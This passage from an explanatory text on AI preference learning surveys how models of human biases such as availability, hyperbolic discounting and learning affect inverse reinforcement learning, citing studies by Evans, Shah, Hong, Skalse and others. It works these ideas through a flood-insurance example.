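| Fluency (recognition time) | 77% | 69.8% | 56.6% |
| Regressed frequency | 100% | 62.8% | 62.1% |

Recall made few predictions because many students knew nobody with either disease. To compare the accounts fairly, Hertwig and colleagues looked at pairs on which two accounts made opposite predictions. Recall best explained the answers of 22 of the 31 students they could classify for cancers, while regressed frequency best explained those of 17 of 26 for infections. Students probably knew more people with cancer than with diseases such as cholera or leprosy, so they may have relied on people they knew when they could think of any with the disease.

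Recall and regressed frequency are hard to separate because recalled cases follow real frequencies fairly well, with rank correlations in pilot studies of 0.61 for cancers and 0.43 for infections. Another weakness is that students made their choices before reporting the cases they could recall, and having just judged a disease to be common may have helped them think of cases.

*How Do People Judge Risks* (Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann, 2012) compared how well recall and dread predict people's judgments of risk. According to the affect heuristic, people judge a risk by the feeling it gives them, so a more dreaded cause of death will seem more common. In the first study, 33 Swiss students judged which of two cancers killed more people. On pairs for which both accounts made a prediction, recall predicted the students' answers 74% of the time and dread 54%. The students also stated how much the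 government should spend to prevent a single death from each cancer. The researchers inferred from these amounts which cancer in each pair a student would prioritize, and recall and dread predicted this about equally well, at 60% and 62%.

The first study is a good test because recalled cases and dread were almost uncorrelated across the cancers. In the second, 85 students considered 41 causes of death, from floods to heart disease, and the two were much more strongly correlated. Recall still predicted judgements of frequency better than dread did, but only by 82% to 77%. Many people seemed to use both. About 35% fitted a process of comparing recalled cases first and turning to dread if those didn't decide it, and 32% fitted a process of combining the two. Only 16% fitted a process that used just one.

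Pachur and colleagues also asked these students how many deaths they could recall from the news, films and novels. Counting media cases as well as personal ones predicted the students' frequency judgements less accurately than counting personal ones alone. On average, students recalled 126 flood deaths from the media and almost none from their own circle, but their median estimate was only 15 flood deaths a year in Switzerland. The real figure was zero, so they overestimated, but by far less than their memories of the media might suggest. Homicide may be an exception. Students recalled about 80 homicides from the media and no deaths from asthma, and they judged the two causes equally common, although asthma killed more than twice as many people as homicide.

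These findings weaken one reason to expect everyone to make the same errors. If people rely mainly on cases in their own circle, their errors will differ more from person to person than if they all rely on the same news, and averaging over people will remove more of the error. But the evidence is limited, because most of the participants were young women at university and the researchers measured memories and feelings without manipulating them. The evidence also concerns causes of death, many of which people encounter among relatives and friends, so it may not apply to plane crashes or terrorist attacks, which most people know about only from the media.

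The householder's flood happened on her own street, so it is the kind of case that seems to influence judgements of frequency most. But her insurance limit is a price, and prices in these studies also reflected dread, so the limit may partly reflect how much she dreads a flood.

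## Choosing a model of how people decide

Knowing whether memory or dread sets the householder's limit is useful to her assistant only if its human model can represent that cause. The Boltzmann-rational model allows only for random error. Researchers have tried several replacements, from models with hand-specified biases to neural networks that assume almost nothing about how people choose.

### Writing the bias in by hand

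Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled people who hold false beliefs and make plans that they later abandon. They started from the Boltzmann formula, also known as softmax, and applied it to sequences of actions:

$$P(a) \propto \exp(\beta\,EU(a))$$

Here $EU(a)$ is the total reward the person expects from action $a$ and from whatever they do afterwards.

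The model also includes hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $d$ steps in the future counts for only $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value. With $k = 1$ and steps of one day, \$110 tomorrow is worth \$55 now, so the person prefers \$100 today. But \$110 in 31 days is worth \$3.44 now, while \$100 in 30 days is worth only \$3.23. The person therefore plans to wait for the larger sum, but changes their mind when the thirtieth day arrives.

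A naive planner assumes that their future self will weigh the options as they do now. A sophisticated planner predicts their future choices correctly. Suppose that lunch at a vegetarian cafe has a reward of 10 and donuts have a reward of 6. The cafe is six steps away, and the shortest route passes a donut shop after four steps.

| Where the person is | Value of donuts | Value of the cafe |
|---|---|---|
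| At the start | 6/5 = 1.2 | 10/7 = 1.43 |
| One step from the donut shop | 6/2 = 3 | 10/4 = 2.5 |

Both planners value the cafe more highly than the donuts, but the naive planner sets out for the cafe and ends up eating donuts. The sophisticated planner knows that this would happen and considers a detour of seven steps that avoids the donut shop. With the detour, the cafe is worth 10/8 = 1.25, slightly more than the 1.2 from donuts, so the sophisticated planner takes it and eats at the cafe.

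Evans and colleagues represent beliefs as a probability $p(s)$ for each possible state $s$ of the world, such as a noodle shop being open or closed. The person updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after seeing something relevant, and calculates expected rewards from them even if they are wrong. A complete explanation of someone's behaviour, $\theta$, therefore consists of their beliefs, their rewards, the type of planner they are, and the values of $k$ and β. The program considers a grid of possible explanations and calculates the probability of each:

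$$P(\theta \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

To find the probability that the person prefers the cafe, the program adds the probabilities of all explanations in which the cafe has the higher reward. This is joint inference, because the program estimates preferences, beliefs and biases together instead of fixing some of them first.

When the program observed someone walk towards the cafe and then turn into the donut shop, two kinds of explanation remained plausible. The person might be choosing almost at random, or they might be a naive planner who valued the cafe more than donuts, but not by enough to resist the donuts. When someone took the detour to the cafe and the noodle shop on that route was closed, the program's explanations also included the possibility that the person had wanted noodles and not known about the closure.

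In one example, the same person ate donuts in two episodes out of three and took the detour to the cafe in the other. The program still gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the cafe visit only as random error. The detour is informative because someone who simply liked donuts would have had no reason to make it. But 0.59 is not much above one half, and it rises if the prior treats very random behaviour as less likely.

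Nobody could check these answers against a true preference, so Evans and colleagues compared them with human judgements. In the first experiment, 120 people who had already seen the person choose the cafe twice gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In the second, people without this background wrote their own explanations, and mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. Their three most common kinds of explanation were also the three the model favoured most. In the third, 50 people saw the episodes with two donut lunches and one cafe lunch, and 54% inferred that the person preferred the cafe.

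That last result is weaker than it looks. If each person gave one answer, the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 68%, which includes an even split. Agreement with human judges also shows only that the model interprets behaviour as they do, and they can be wrong. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

### Adding availability to the same equations

Evans and colleagues did not model the availability heuristic, but it would enter their equations through $p(s)$. A simple version multiplies the true probability of each state by how readily the person recalls instances of it, $a(s)$, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

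$$\tilde p(s) = \frac{p(s)\,a(s)}{\sum_{s'} p(s')\,a(s')}$$

If the householder recalls years with a flood 3.06 times as readily as years without one, a true probability of 1% becomes a judged probability of 3%. The chance that she buys insurance at a price of $c$ is then

$$P(\text{buys}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\beta\,(\tilde p\,w \times 20{,}000 - c)\right)}$$

where $w$ is the weight she gives to the loss.

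As before, a judged probability of 3% with a weight of 1 and an accurate 1% with a weight of 3 both give a limit of 600. The model can separate them if it includes an assumption about forgetting. Suppose that the extra ease of recalling floods halves every year, so that after one year flood years are 2.03 times as easy to recall as other years. If she overrates floods, her limit should fall to about 402 after one year and 301 after two. If she knows the odds and gives the loss a weight of 3, her limit should stay at 600.

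Suppose that a year after the flood, someone offers her insurance at 450 and she turns it down. With β = 0.01, she would do this 62% of the time if she had been overestimating the chance of a flood, and 18% of the time if she had known the odds all along. If the assistant considered the two explanations equally likely beforehand, it should now assign the first a probability of 77%. The same offer just after the flood would not have helped the assistant distinguish between the explanations, because both predict the same choice.

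This approach needs little data, since one well-chosen offer can change the probabilities a lot. It is also easy to inspect, because each parameter has a meaning. But it can give the wrong answer if the true explanation isn't on its list. If her dread of floods faded at the same rate as her memory, she would turn down the offer for a reason not on the list, and the assistant would wrongly infer that her beliefs had changed.

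*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the danger of modelling the wrong bias with a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, a common error called the planning fallacy. A system that models only hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing.

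### Modelling a person who is still learning

A hand-written model can also describe how beliefs change with experience. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated people who did not know the consequences of their actions and learned them by trial and error. They found that someone who is still learning can reveal more about their preferences than an expert does.

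In the simplest example, a person can take one of two actions, and each produces either an apple or a banana. When both actions are equally likely to produce either fruit, an expert knows that it doesn't matter which one they take, so their choice doesn't reveal which fruit they prefer. A learner who has just received an apple repeats the action if they prefer apples and switches if they prefer bananas, so an observer can infer the preference from what they do next.

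The modeller has to know that the person is learning. In a larger simulation with 25 possible rewards, a system that assumed learners were experts did little better than guessing. Modelling the person as a learner was usually enough, even with the wrong learning parameters. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* extends the theory to people whose choices approach a Boltzmann-rational policy over time, and to people whose average loss compared with the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. For each kind of learner, it proves that some methods of inferring preferences have guarantees, or that such guarantees are impossible.

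Both lines of work assume that learners improve. The householder may not, because each new flood would revive the vivid memories that distorted her judgement. A model in which her beliefs settle on the true frequency of floods would then lead to wrong inferences from her choices after each flood, however long the period of observation.

### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues asked whether a system could learn a person's biases instead of relying on the modeller to list them. They replaced the fixed planner with a neural network that takes a description of the environment and a reward, and produces a policy. Training can adjust the network until its policies match the person's. The system can then hold the network fixed and search for the reward that makes the network reproduce the person's behaviour in a new task.

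Even unlimited data cannot separate how a person plans from the reward they are pursuing without further assumptions. One group of researchers therefore assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. They then tried two methods, each of which added one more assumption.

- The first method assumes that the modeller knows the reward in some tasks. The system learns the planner from those tasks and uses it to infer the reward in the others.
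- The second assumes that the person is close to optimal. The system first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together until they fit the person's behaviour.

Shah and colleagues tested both methods on simulated people who moved around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some were naive or sophisticated planners like those of Evans and colleagues, and others looked only a few steps ahead or misjudged probabilities. Each type had one version that made random errors and one that didn't. For the first method, the system was given 7,000 policies with known rewards and inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. The second method used 8,000 policies with no known rewards. Shah and colleagues scored the methods by the true reward that an optimal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward, as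 a percentage of the maximum.

| Simulated person | Network trained on optimal planner | Network trained on Boltzmann-rational planner | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, no rewards known | Exact planner, no bias assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 types | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
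| Overconfident, with random errors | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |

Learning the bias raised the average score by 7 to 10 points over the better of the two fixed assumptions. Shah and colleagues considered this gain small compared with the loss in score from using a neural network. When they replaced the network with an exact planning algorithm, the score for optimal people rose to 98.1%.

Their results support a narrower conclusion. The exact planner did better than both learning methods for all six types of people who made no random errors, including the biased ones. This is probably because these people usually reached the best square in the end, so the system could locate it. For all six types who did make random errors, as real people do, the second learning method did better than the exact planner. A fairer comparison would have included an exact planner that allowed for random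 errors, but they did not report one.

The study is less encouraging about availability than these scores suggest. Shah and colleagues left the heuristic out because its effects depend too heavily on context to transfer to a grid. They used simpler errors, such as overconfidence, where a person thinks the most likely result of each move is even likelier than it is. The method requires an error that is the same everywhere, as this one is. But the householder overrates floods and judges fires correctly, so a planner learned from her fire insurance would miss her error.

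The first method also needs tasks with known rewards. Researchers can create them by paying people to reach a stated goal, as in the jelly bean experiments. The modeller must then assume that people make the same errors in the experiment as in the decisions that matter, and that they want only the payment.

### Deriving heuristics from limited resources

A modeller can calculate which heuristics a person with limited time and attention ought to use, instead of listing heuristics or learning them from behaviour. This approach relies on resource rationality, the view that a heuristic is the best use of limited time, memory and computation. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (Krueger, Callaway and colleagues, 2022) applied it to choices between gambles. The journal version appeared in *Psychological Review* in 2024 as *Identifying resource-rational heuristics for risky choice*.

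Krueger and colleagues asked participants to choose among six gambles. Each gamble had a payoff for each of four outcomes, whose probabilities were shown. The 24 payoffs were hidden, and participants usually lost a few points for each one they uncovered. The researchers treated thinking as a series of decisions. At each step, the person either uncovers another payoff or stops and picks the gamble that looks best so far. A heuristic is then a rule for what to uncover next and when to stop, and a computer can search for the rule that earns the most points after these deductions.

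A small calculation shows how this can produce familiar heuristics. Suppose that payoffs average zero with a standard deviation of 100, and each click deducts 5 points. Uncovering a gamble's payoff for an outcome with a 70% probability is worth about 28 points, because the person can choose the gamble if the payoff is good and avoid it if the payoff is bad. For an outcome with a 10% probability, a click is worth only 4 points, less than the 5 it deducts. The person should therefore look only at the likely outcome, as someone using take-the-best does.

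Now suppose the first click reveals a payoff of 143, which makes that gamble worth 100 on average. A second gamble is unlikely to be better, so looking at one is worth only 2.4 points, and the person should stop.

The computer's search produced this combination of looking only at the most likely outcome and stopping at the first payoff that is good enough, which Krueger and colleagues describe as a new heuristic. In a second new heuristic, the person then checks the next most likely outcome for the most promising gambles. The search also rediscovered take-the-best and the weighted sum.

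They then ran the experiment with 2,368 people in 50 conditions, which differed in the stakes, the cost of a click and how unequal the probabilities were. Participants used all four strategies and mostly switched between them as the model predicted. When clicks cost more, for instance, they relied more on the first new heuristic, which needs the fewest clicks. But they made 3.8 fewer clicks than the model on average and earned only 57.1% as many points. Krueger and colleagues attribute 63% of the shortfall to participants picking the wrong strategy, and more than half of this came from people who gambled at random when they should have looked at something. Another 23% could reflect demands on people that the model leaves out, such as the effort of clicking.

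The theory appeals to modellers because it predicts heuristics in situations nobody has studied, without a new parameter for each one. To infer someone's preferences from it, a learner would work backwards from their clicks and choices to the rewards that would make this behaviour worthwhile. Krueger and colleagues did not need to do this, because they knew what each point was worth. In general, the learner could infer only the ratio of reward to effort, because someone who cares twice as much about the outcome and finds each click twice as tiresome would click in the same places.

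Deriving the heuristic can also force an answer that the evidence doesn't support. Lieder and colleagues' sampling rule for availability is a resource-rational model. If the householder followed it, floods would make up half of the outcomes she imagined, as crashes did in the trip example. If she fully corrected for this oversampling, she would judge the risk at about 1%, and her limit of 600 would imply that she weights the loss at 3. If she made no correction, she would judge the risk at 50%, and the same limit would imply a weight of 0.06. The theory excludes a judged risk of 3% with a weight of 1, unless the modeller allows for partial correction, which would bring back a free parameter.

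The shortfall in points suggests a more general problem. A participant who gambled at random may have been careless, but a learner that assumed people make the best use of their limited resources would infer that the person hardly cared about the money or found clicking very unpleasant.

### Fitting flexible models to many choices

With enough data, a modeller can let a neural network find the pattern in people's choices. For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices for 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier data set. They fitted a series of models with fewer and fewer restrictions and tested each on pairs that had not been used to fit it. They measured accuracy as the share of pairs for which the model correctly predicted which gamble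 most people chose.

| Model | What it allows | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Any curve relating money to reward | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Any distortion of probabilities as well | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two reward curves and two distortions, mixed according to the problem | 84.15% |
| Unrestricted network | Anything, including effects of one gamble on the value of the other | 84.81% |

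The amount of data affected which theory did best. Cumulative prospect theory, the most popular modern version, beat the original on data sets the size of earlier experiments but did slightly worse on the full data set.

The biggest improvement came from letting the value of a gamble depend on the gamble beside it. This makes it harder to infer a reward, because the best predictor no longer gives each option a value of its own. The mixture model restores some structure, but it contains two reward curves, one of which gives losses more weight than gains. An even chance of winning 110 or losing 100 is worth 5 if money counts at face value, but −45 if losses count double. The model can predict which curve will describe people's choices in a given problem, but it can't determine which curve, if either, represents what people want.

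Later work extended this approach well beyond gambles. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 70B trained further on the results of psychological experiments. According to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, the training data contain over ten million decisions by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments, all written as text. Centaur predicted people's responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments.

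Critics accept that Centaur predicts well, but they dispute what we can conclude from this about the mind. *Centaur: A model without a theory* praises the data set as a resource but rejects the claim that the model advances a unified theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether similar behaviour implies similar mental processes. According to the University of Bristol, Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues ran their own tests and found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from those of people.

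In an earlier study, volunteers who watched games similar to rock, paper, scissors could work out the strategies of human players but struggled when a statistical equation generated the moves. Centaur, a network trained on millions of human decisions, showed the same difference. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that he takes this as a sign that Centaur has picked up something important about human cognition. The result fits his view, but a network trained on so many human decisions might predict human players better than artificial ones whatever its internal workings are.

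A modeller could try to extract the heuristics from such a network after training it. Binz and colleagues did something like this for a single experiment, where they used Centaur to find a simpler model in which people combine heuristics instead of using a weighted sum. But the method may not work in general. *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* argues from results in computational learning theory that converting a predictive model into an equally accurate interpretable one is sometimes intractable.

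### Why accurate prediction does not reveal what people value

Even if the householder's assistant could predict choices perfectly, it would still have to work out what the householder values. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit. A model can correctly predict that this person will smoke tomorrow and still be wrong about what the person values.

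Shah and colleagues found that how well a method predicts people's moves can differ greatly from how well it infers their rewards. They scored the rewards each method inferred, and also tested how well it predicted moves in new grids with the same rewards but different walls. The table gives the results for people who planned optimally.

| Method | Moves predicted correctly | Reward earned from the inferred reward |
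|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Learned planner that started close to optimal | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learned planner with no such start | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The method that best predicted people's moves was nearly useless for inferring their rewards. Predictive accuracy would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing between these methods. Without the assumption that people are close to optimal, errors in the network and in the inferred rewards could offset each other, so the two could fit the behaviour even when both were wrong. The exact planner predicted few moves correctly, partly because several moves are often equally good and it has no way to predict which one a person will take. Yet an optimal planner using the exact planner's inferred rewards went almost exactly where the person wanted to go.

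### Language models as models of people

Language models are trained on a lot of writing about how people think, so a modeller might ask one to explain someone's behaviour instead of writing down a formula. Researchers reported in 2024 that language models assume people are more rational than they are. An assistant with this tendency would misread the householder's limit in the same way as a model that assumes accurate beliefs, but its assumption would be unstated, so nobody could check it.

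Centaur suggests that further training on human data can make a language model much better at predicting people's choices. But the records it learned from do not label which choices were errors. Such training can correct a model's tendency to predict rational choices without teaching it which choices people would want an assistant to copy.

Another option is to describe a person to a language model and let it choose on that person's behalf. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested how faithfully three recent models follow such descriptions. They gave the models instructions based on 24 profiles, such as caring only about the environment, or equally about their own and others' money, and had them play three games in which these aims could conflict. Because the subjects were language models,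 the results don't directly measure human preferences.

Abels and colleagues inferred preferences from the models' moves using a method similar to that of Evans and colleagues. They estimated the weights on money, equality and the environment together with several kinds of imperfect choice, including discounting, looking only one step ahead, repeating the previous move and choosing at random. A simple version of one of their games shows why they had to estimate these together. Suppose each token a player contributes returns 0.4 tokens to that player and gives 0.8 to the partner, so contributing costs the player 0.6. If the partner copies the player's last move, a contribution now brings back 0.8 in the next round. A selfish player who plans ahead will contribute, and so will a short-sighted player who puts more than 43% of the weight on the partner's money. In the last round, when the partner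 can no longer respond, only the short-sighted player still contributes.

The inferred preferences broadly followed the instructions, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games. The models were much less reliable with intermediate priorities. Profiles that gave money a weight of one third or one half produced nearly the same average estimates, 0.47 and 0.48. When the instructions were to care only about the environment, the estimated weight was 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another. A language model asked to act for a person with moderate concerns could therefore follow quite different priorities depending on the situation.

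Abels and colleagues also gave the models 15 tests of preferences, such as dividing money between themselves and someone else. Ten were established, and the researchers designed the other five. Without a profile, the models weighted their own money and the other player's about equally in these tests, but in the games they put nearly all the weight on their own. Asking a language model about its priorities, or those of a person it represents, is therefore a poor substitute for observing its choices.

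Estimating preferences and imperfections together predicted new choices better than assuming that the models acted optimally on their instructions. But Abels and colleagues state that this does not show there is only one way to separate the two. Their estimates start from a prior that favours careful planning and few random choices, much as Shah and colleagues' second method starts from an optimal planner. Abels and colleagues also told the models exactly how the partner would behave, which removed the false beliefs that make the householder's choices hard to interpret.

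### Combining structure and data

Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground between learning flexibly and relying on what is already known about human biases. Peterson and colleagues' results suggest that a model with more built-in structure need not be much less accurate. Their mixture of theories predicted choices almost as well as the unrestricted network and reached good performance with less data.

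A modeller could specify the householder's recall term by hand and estimate its size and how fast it fades from data on many other households. These households would have been flooded at different times and would also have said how likely they thought another flood was. The modeller would then need the householder's own choices mainly to estimate how much weight she gives to the loss. The modeller could also test the assumption about forgetting on the other households' data, but would still have to assume that her memory works roughly like theirs.

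The assistant can act without settling on one explanation. After she turned down the offer of 450, it gave a 77% probability to the explanation in which flood insurance is really worth 200 to her and 23% to the one in which it is worth 600, which makes the average value about 291. The assistant should therefore buy the insurance at 250, although it is probably worth less than that to her. Buying it would lose her 50 if it is worth 200, but going without would lose her 350 if she does weight the loss at three and it is worth 600.

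## Testing what a wrong model of the chooser costs

The assistant's 77% depends on the assumption that the extra ease of recalling floods halves every year. The householder's memory may fade faster or slower than that. Every model of a person contains errors of this kind. Some of them hardly change the inferred reward and others reverse it, so a modeller needs to find out which errors matter before relying on the result.

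### Good predictions from the wrong values

Two AI researchers have argued that a model that is wrong about a person's values can even predict their behaviour better than one that is nearly right. In one example, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but only if its details were right. If it wrongly predicted a day off every fortnight, it would be right on only 93 days, and a modeller who chose by predictive accuracy would pick the model with the wrong values.

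More projects of the same kind would not change the comparison. The mistake would matter once a shortcut to the goal appeared, because the person would take it but the chosen model would predict more boring work. The researchers suggest focusing on the predictions most closely tied to the reward, which here are those about day 100 and the shortcut.

### When a bias reveals more than rational choice

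Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much different biases help or hinder a learner. They used simulated people, because nobody can give a real person a chosen bias or look up the person's true reward afterwards. They started from the Bellman equation, which describes how a rational planner values a situation $s$:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

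For each action, the planner adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the situation that follows and averages over the possible outcomes. It then takes the action with the highest average. Each simulated bias changes one part of this calculation.

| Part changed | Simulated biases |
|---|---|
| Taking the best action | Random error, as in the Boltzmann-rational model |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Misjudging one's control over chance; optimism or pessimism |
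| Reward | Prospect bias, in which large gains and losses count for less than their full size and losses can count more than gains |
| Adding up rewards over time | Caring about the most intense moment instead of the total |
| Weight of the future | Steep discounting, hyperbolic discounting, or planning only a few steps ahead |

In 20 small random environments, a learner that knew the person's exact bias watched up to 30 actions and inferred which of 64 possible rewards the person was pursuing. With enough data, the learner did better with a biased person than with a rational one for at least one strength of every bias except prospect bias.

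This can happen because a rational person may do the same thing under many different rewards. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead always merged into the gap between two cars. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Chan and colleagues' scores, converted to probabilities, mean that the learner typically gave the true reward a probability of 50% for drivers who planned three steps ahead, 44% for five and 25% for seven, which is the same as guessing.

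Random error can be informative for the same reason. A perfectly rational person always chooses the better option, however small its advantage, whereas a Boltzmann-rational person's choices also reveal the size of the difference.

The advantage depends on having the right human model. When the learner assumed Boltzmann-rational choice but the person had another bias, its inferences became much worse, and sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. In one environment, a person who planned at most four steps ahead headed for a small reward because a larger one was beyond that range. A learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality would infer that the small reward was worth nearly as much as the large one, and more observations would make it more confident in this error.

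An approximate model was often enough. A learner with the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rational choice. So did a learner that confused steep discounting with planning a few steps ahead. Horter and colleagues found that allowing for bias in RLHF also improved the learned reward, even though their method detected the bias imperfectly.

### When small modelling errors stay small

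Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* whether a nearly correct model of a human guarantees a nearly correct inferred reward. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted and actual choice probabilities agree and grows as they differ more.

Their first result is that no such guarantee holds in general. Suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a reward parameter θ determines whether they prefer numbers near 0 or near 1. The person is Boltzmann-rational except that, when θ is almost 0, they enormously overrate a tiny interval next to 1. A learner whose model omits this exception will see the person pick 1 and infer that θ is close to 1, when it is close to 0. The interval can be so narrow that the person picks from it once in a million choices, which makes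 the divergence only about 0.00002.

Hong and colleagues prove that they can construct a person like this for any set of observations, if actions vary continuously. They also explain that the case is unlikely to occur, because the construction places the person's odd behaviour at exactly the actions the learner saw, and the person would almost never take those actions.

Their second result rules out such cases with a condition called strong log-concavity. As the reward parameter changes, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards by at least some amount $c$. An action that has become less likely as the parameter rises therefore cannot become more likely again. If both the person and the human model satisfy this condition, then

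$$E\big[(\hat\theta-\theta)^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the inferred parameter, θ is the true one and $D$ is the average divergence in the situations the person meets.

To see how much protection this gives, suppose again that A is better than B by 1 and β = 1, and that the modeller knows the difference lies between −1 and 1. With unlimited data, the bound gives the following limits.

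| Shortcut's effect on the log odds of A | Divergence $D$ | Curvature $c$ | Largest error the bound allows | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 0.0023 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| −1.5 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 2.8 | 1.5 |

With the weaker shortcut, the learner is guaranteed to rank A above B. With the stronger one, the bound is useless because two values between −1 and 1 can't be 2.8 apart, and the learner ranks the options wrongly. The result supports refining a model of the human that is already close to correct, but it doesn't show that a strong bias is harmless.

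The condition can also fail for ordinary behaviour. In a version of Hong and colleagues' counterexample, one road leads to a cafe worth θ and a shop worth 10 − θ, and another leads to a park worth 6. The person takes the first road if θ is below 4 or above 6, so that choice is consistent with the person placing either a low or a high value on the cafe.

Hong and colleagues then checked whether realistic biases cause sudden large errors. In three grid environments, simulated people underestimated how often they would slip or cared too little about the future. In a spacecraft-landing game, simulated pilots misjudged the engines or were still learning to fly. The error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the divergence, without sudden jumps. The researchers also recorded ten real people, who tended to crash because they did not allow for gravity, and trained a network to imitate them.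 The more closely the human model matched this network, the more accurate the inferred reward was.

These experiments are encouraging but easier than most real problems. Each had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, and it lay in a known range. In the test with human data, the researchers improved the human model by mixing in more and more of the behaviour it was supposed to predict. A modeller who adds a plausible but wrong bias may make the model less accurate instead.

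### Which errors inverse reinforcement learning tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors in the model of how a person chooses still leave the inferred reward usable when the learner knows the person's behavior exactly. They used two standards for usable, which were that the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one, or that it ranks all policies in the same order. The second standard matters when the best policy is unavailable and an assistant has to choose among the others.

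| How the person differs from the Boltzmann-rational model | Same best policies guaranteed? | Same ranking guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| A different β | Yes | Yes |
| Different probabilities, but the best action is always the most likely | Yes | No |
| The best action is sometimes not the most likely | No | No |
| A different discount factor, or different beliefs about what actions lead to | No | No |

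In the two-option example, the learner still finds the better option if the person uses the stronger shortcut for a fifth of the choices, but not if they use it for all of them. The guarantee for a wrong β applies only to a person whose β stays the same, so it doesn't cover Xing's raters, whose attention varies between comparisons. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no errors.

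The last row of the table is the most worrying for modelling availability, because a person who judges probabilities by recall has different beliefs about what actions lead to. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a tiny error in the learner's assumption about these beliefs can make the inferred reward very wrong. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies the same way, to 1, when one is the reverse of the other. If the learner's assumption about beliefs or about the discount factor is wrong by any amount, a distance below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed.

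The householder's insurance shows how such a large error could arise. Suppose her reward for going uninsured includes an extra $99X$ in a flood year and $-X$ in a dry year. If she thinks a flood has a 1% chance, the two terms cancel on average, because $0.01 \times 99X = 0.99 \times X$. If she thinks it has a 3% chance, they add $2X$ to the expected value of going uninsured. A learner that assumes she believes 1% when she believes 3% would treat the whole $2X$ as something she wants, and $X$ can be as large as we like. A smaller mistake about her beliefs would produce the same error with a larger $X$.

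The later paper also proves that small errors in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred reward under any human model in which behaviour changes continuously with reward. With β = 1, a person who values A more than B by 0.01 chooses A 50.25% of the time, and a person who values A less than B by 0.01 chooses A 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the observed rate can therefore reverse the inferred preference.

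### Why the optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible

Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that covers every possible reward, so one counterexample defeats it. Hong and colleagues' bound applies to people and human models that satisfy the paper's condition, and it averages over the data a person would typically produce. Both results can be true because the counterexamples may be rare, or the modeller may have good reason to exclude them.

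We have no reason to think the householder's reward contains huge amounts that cancel at a probability of exactly 1%. If the modeller assumes that a flood lowers her reward by some multiple of 20,000 and a dry year leaves it unchanged, $X$ must be zero. Mistaking a belief of 3% for 1% then triples the inferred weight, which is the largest error it can cause. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards can remove some of their negative results if the true reward satisfies the restriction.

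The two groups also measure errors differently. Hong and colleagues use the squared difference between the true and inferred reward parameters, which is small when option A is better by 0.01 and the learner infers that it is worse by 0.01. Skalse and Abate object that these two rewards lead to opposite policies. Their measure ignores the size of the rewards, so it counts this error as the largest possible. If the person is nearly indifferent, choosing the wrong option loses only 0.01, and the squared difference is the better guide. But if A is better by 10 and the person hardly notices, with β = 0.001, the person's choices look the same and choosing the wrong option loses 10.

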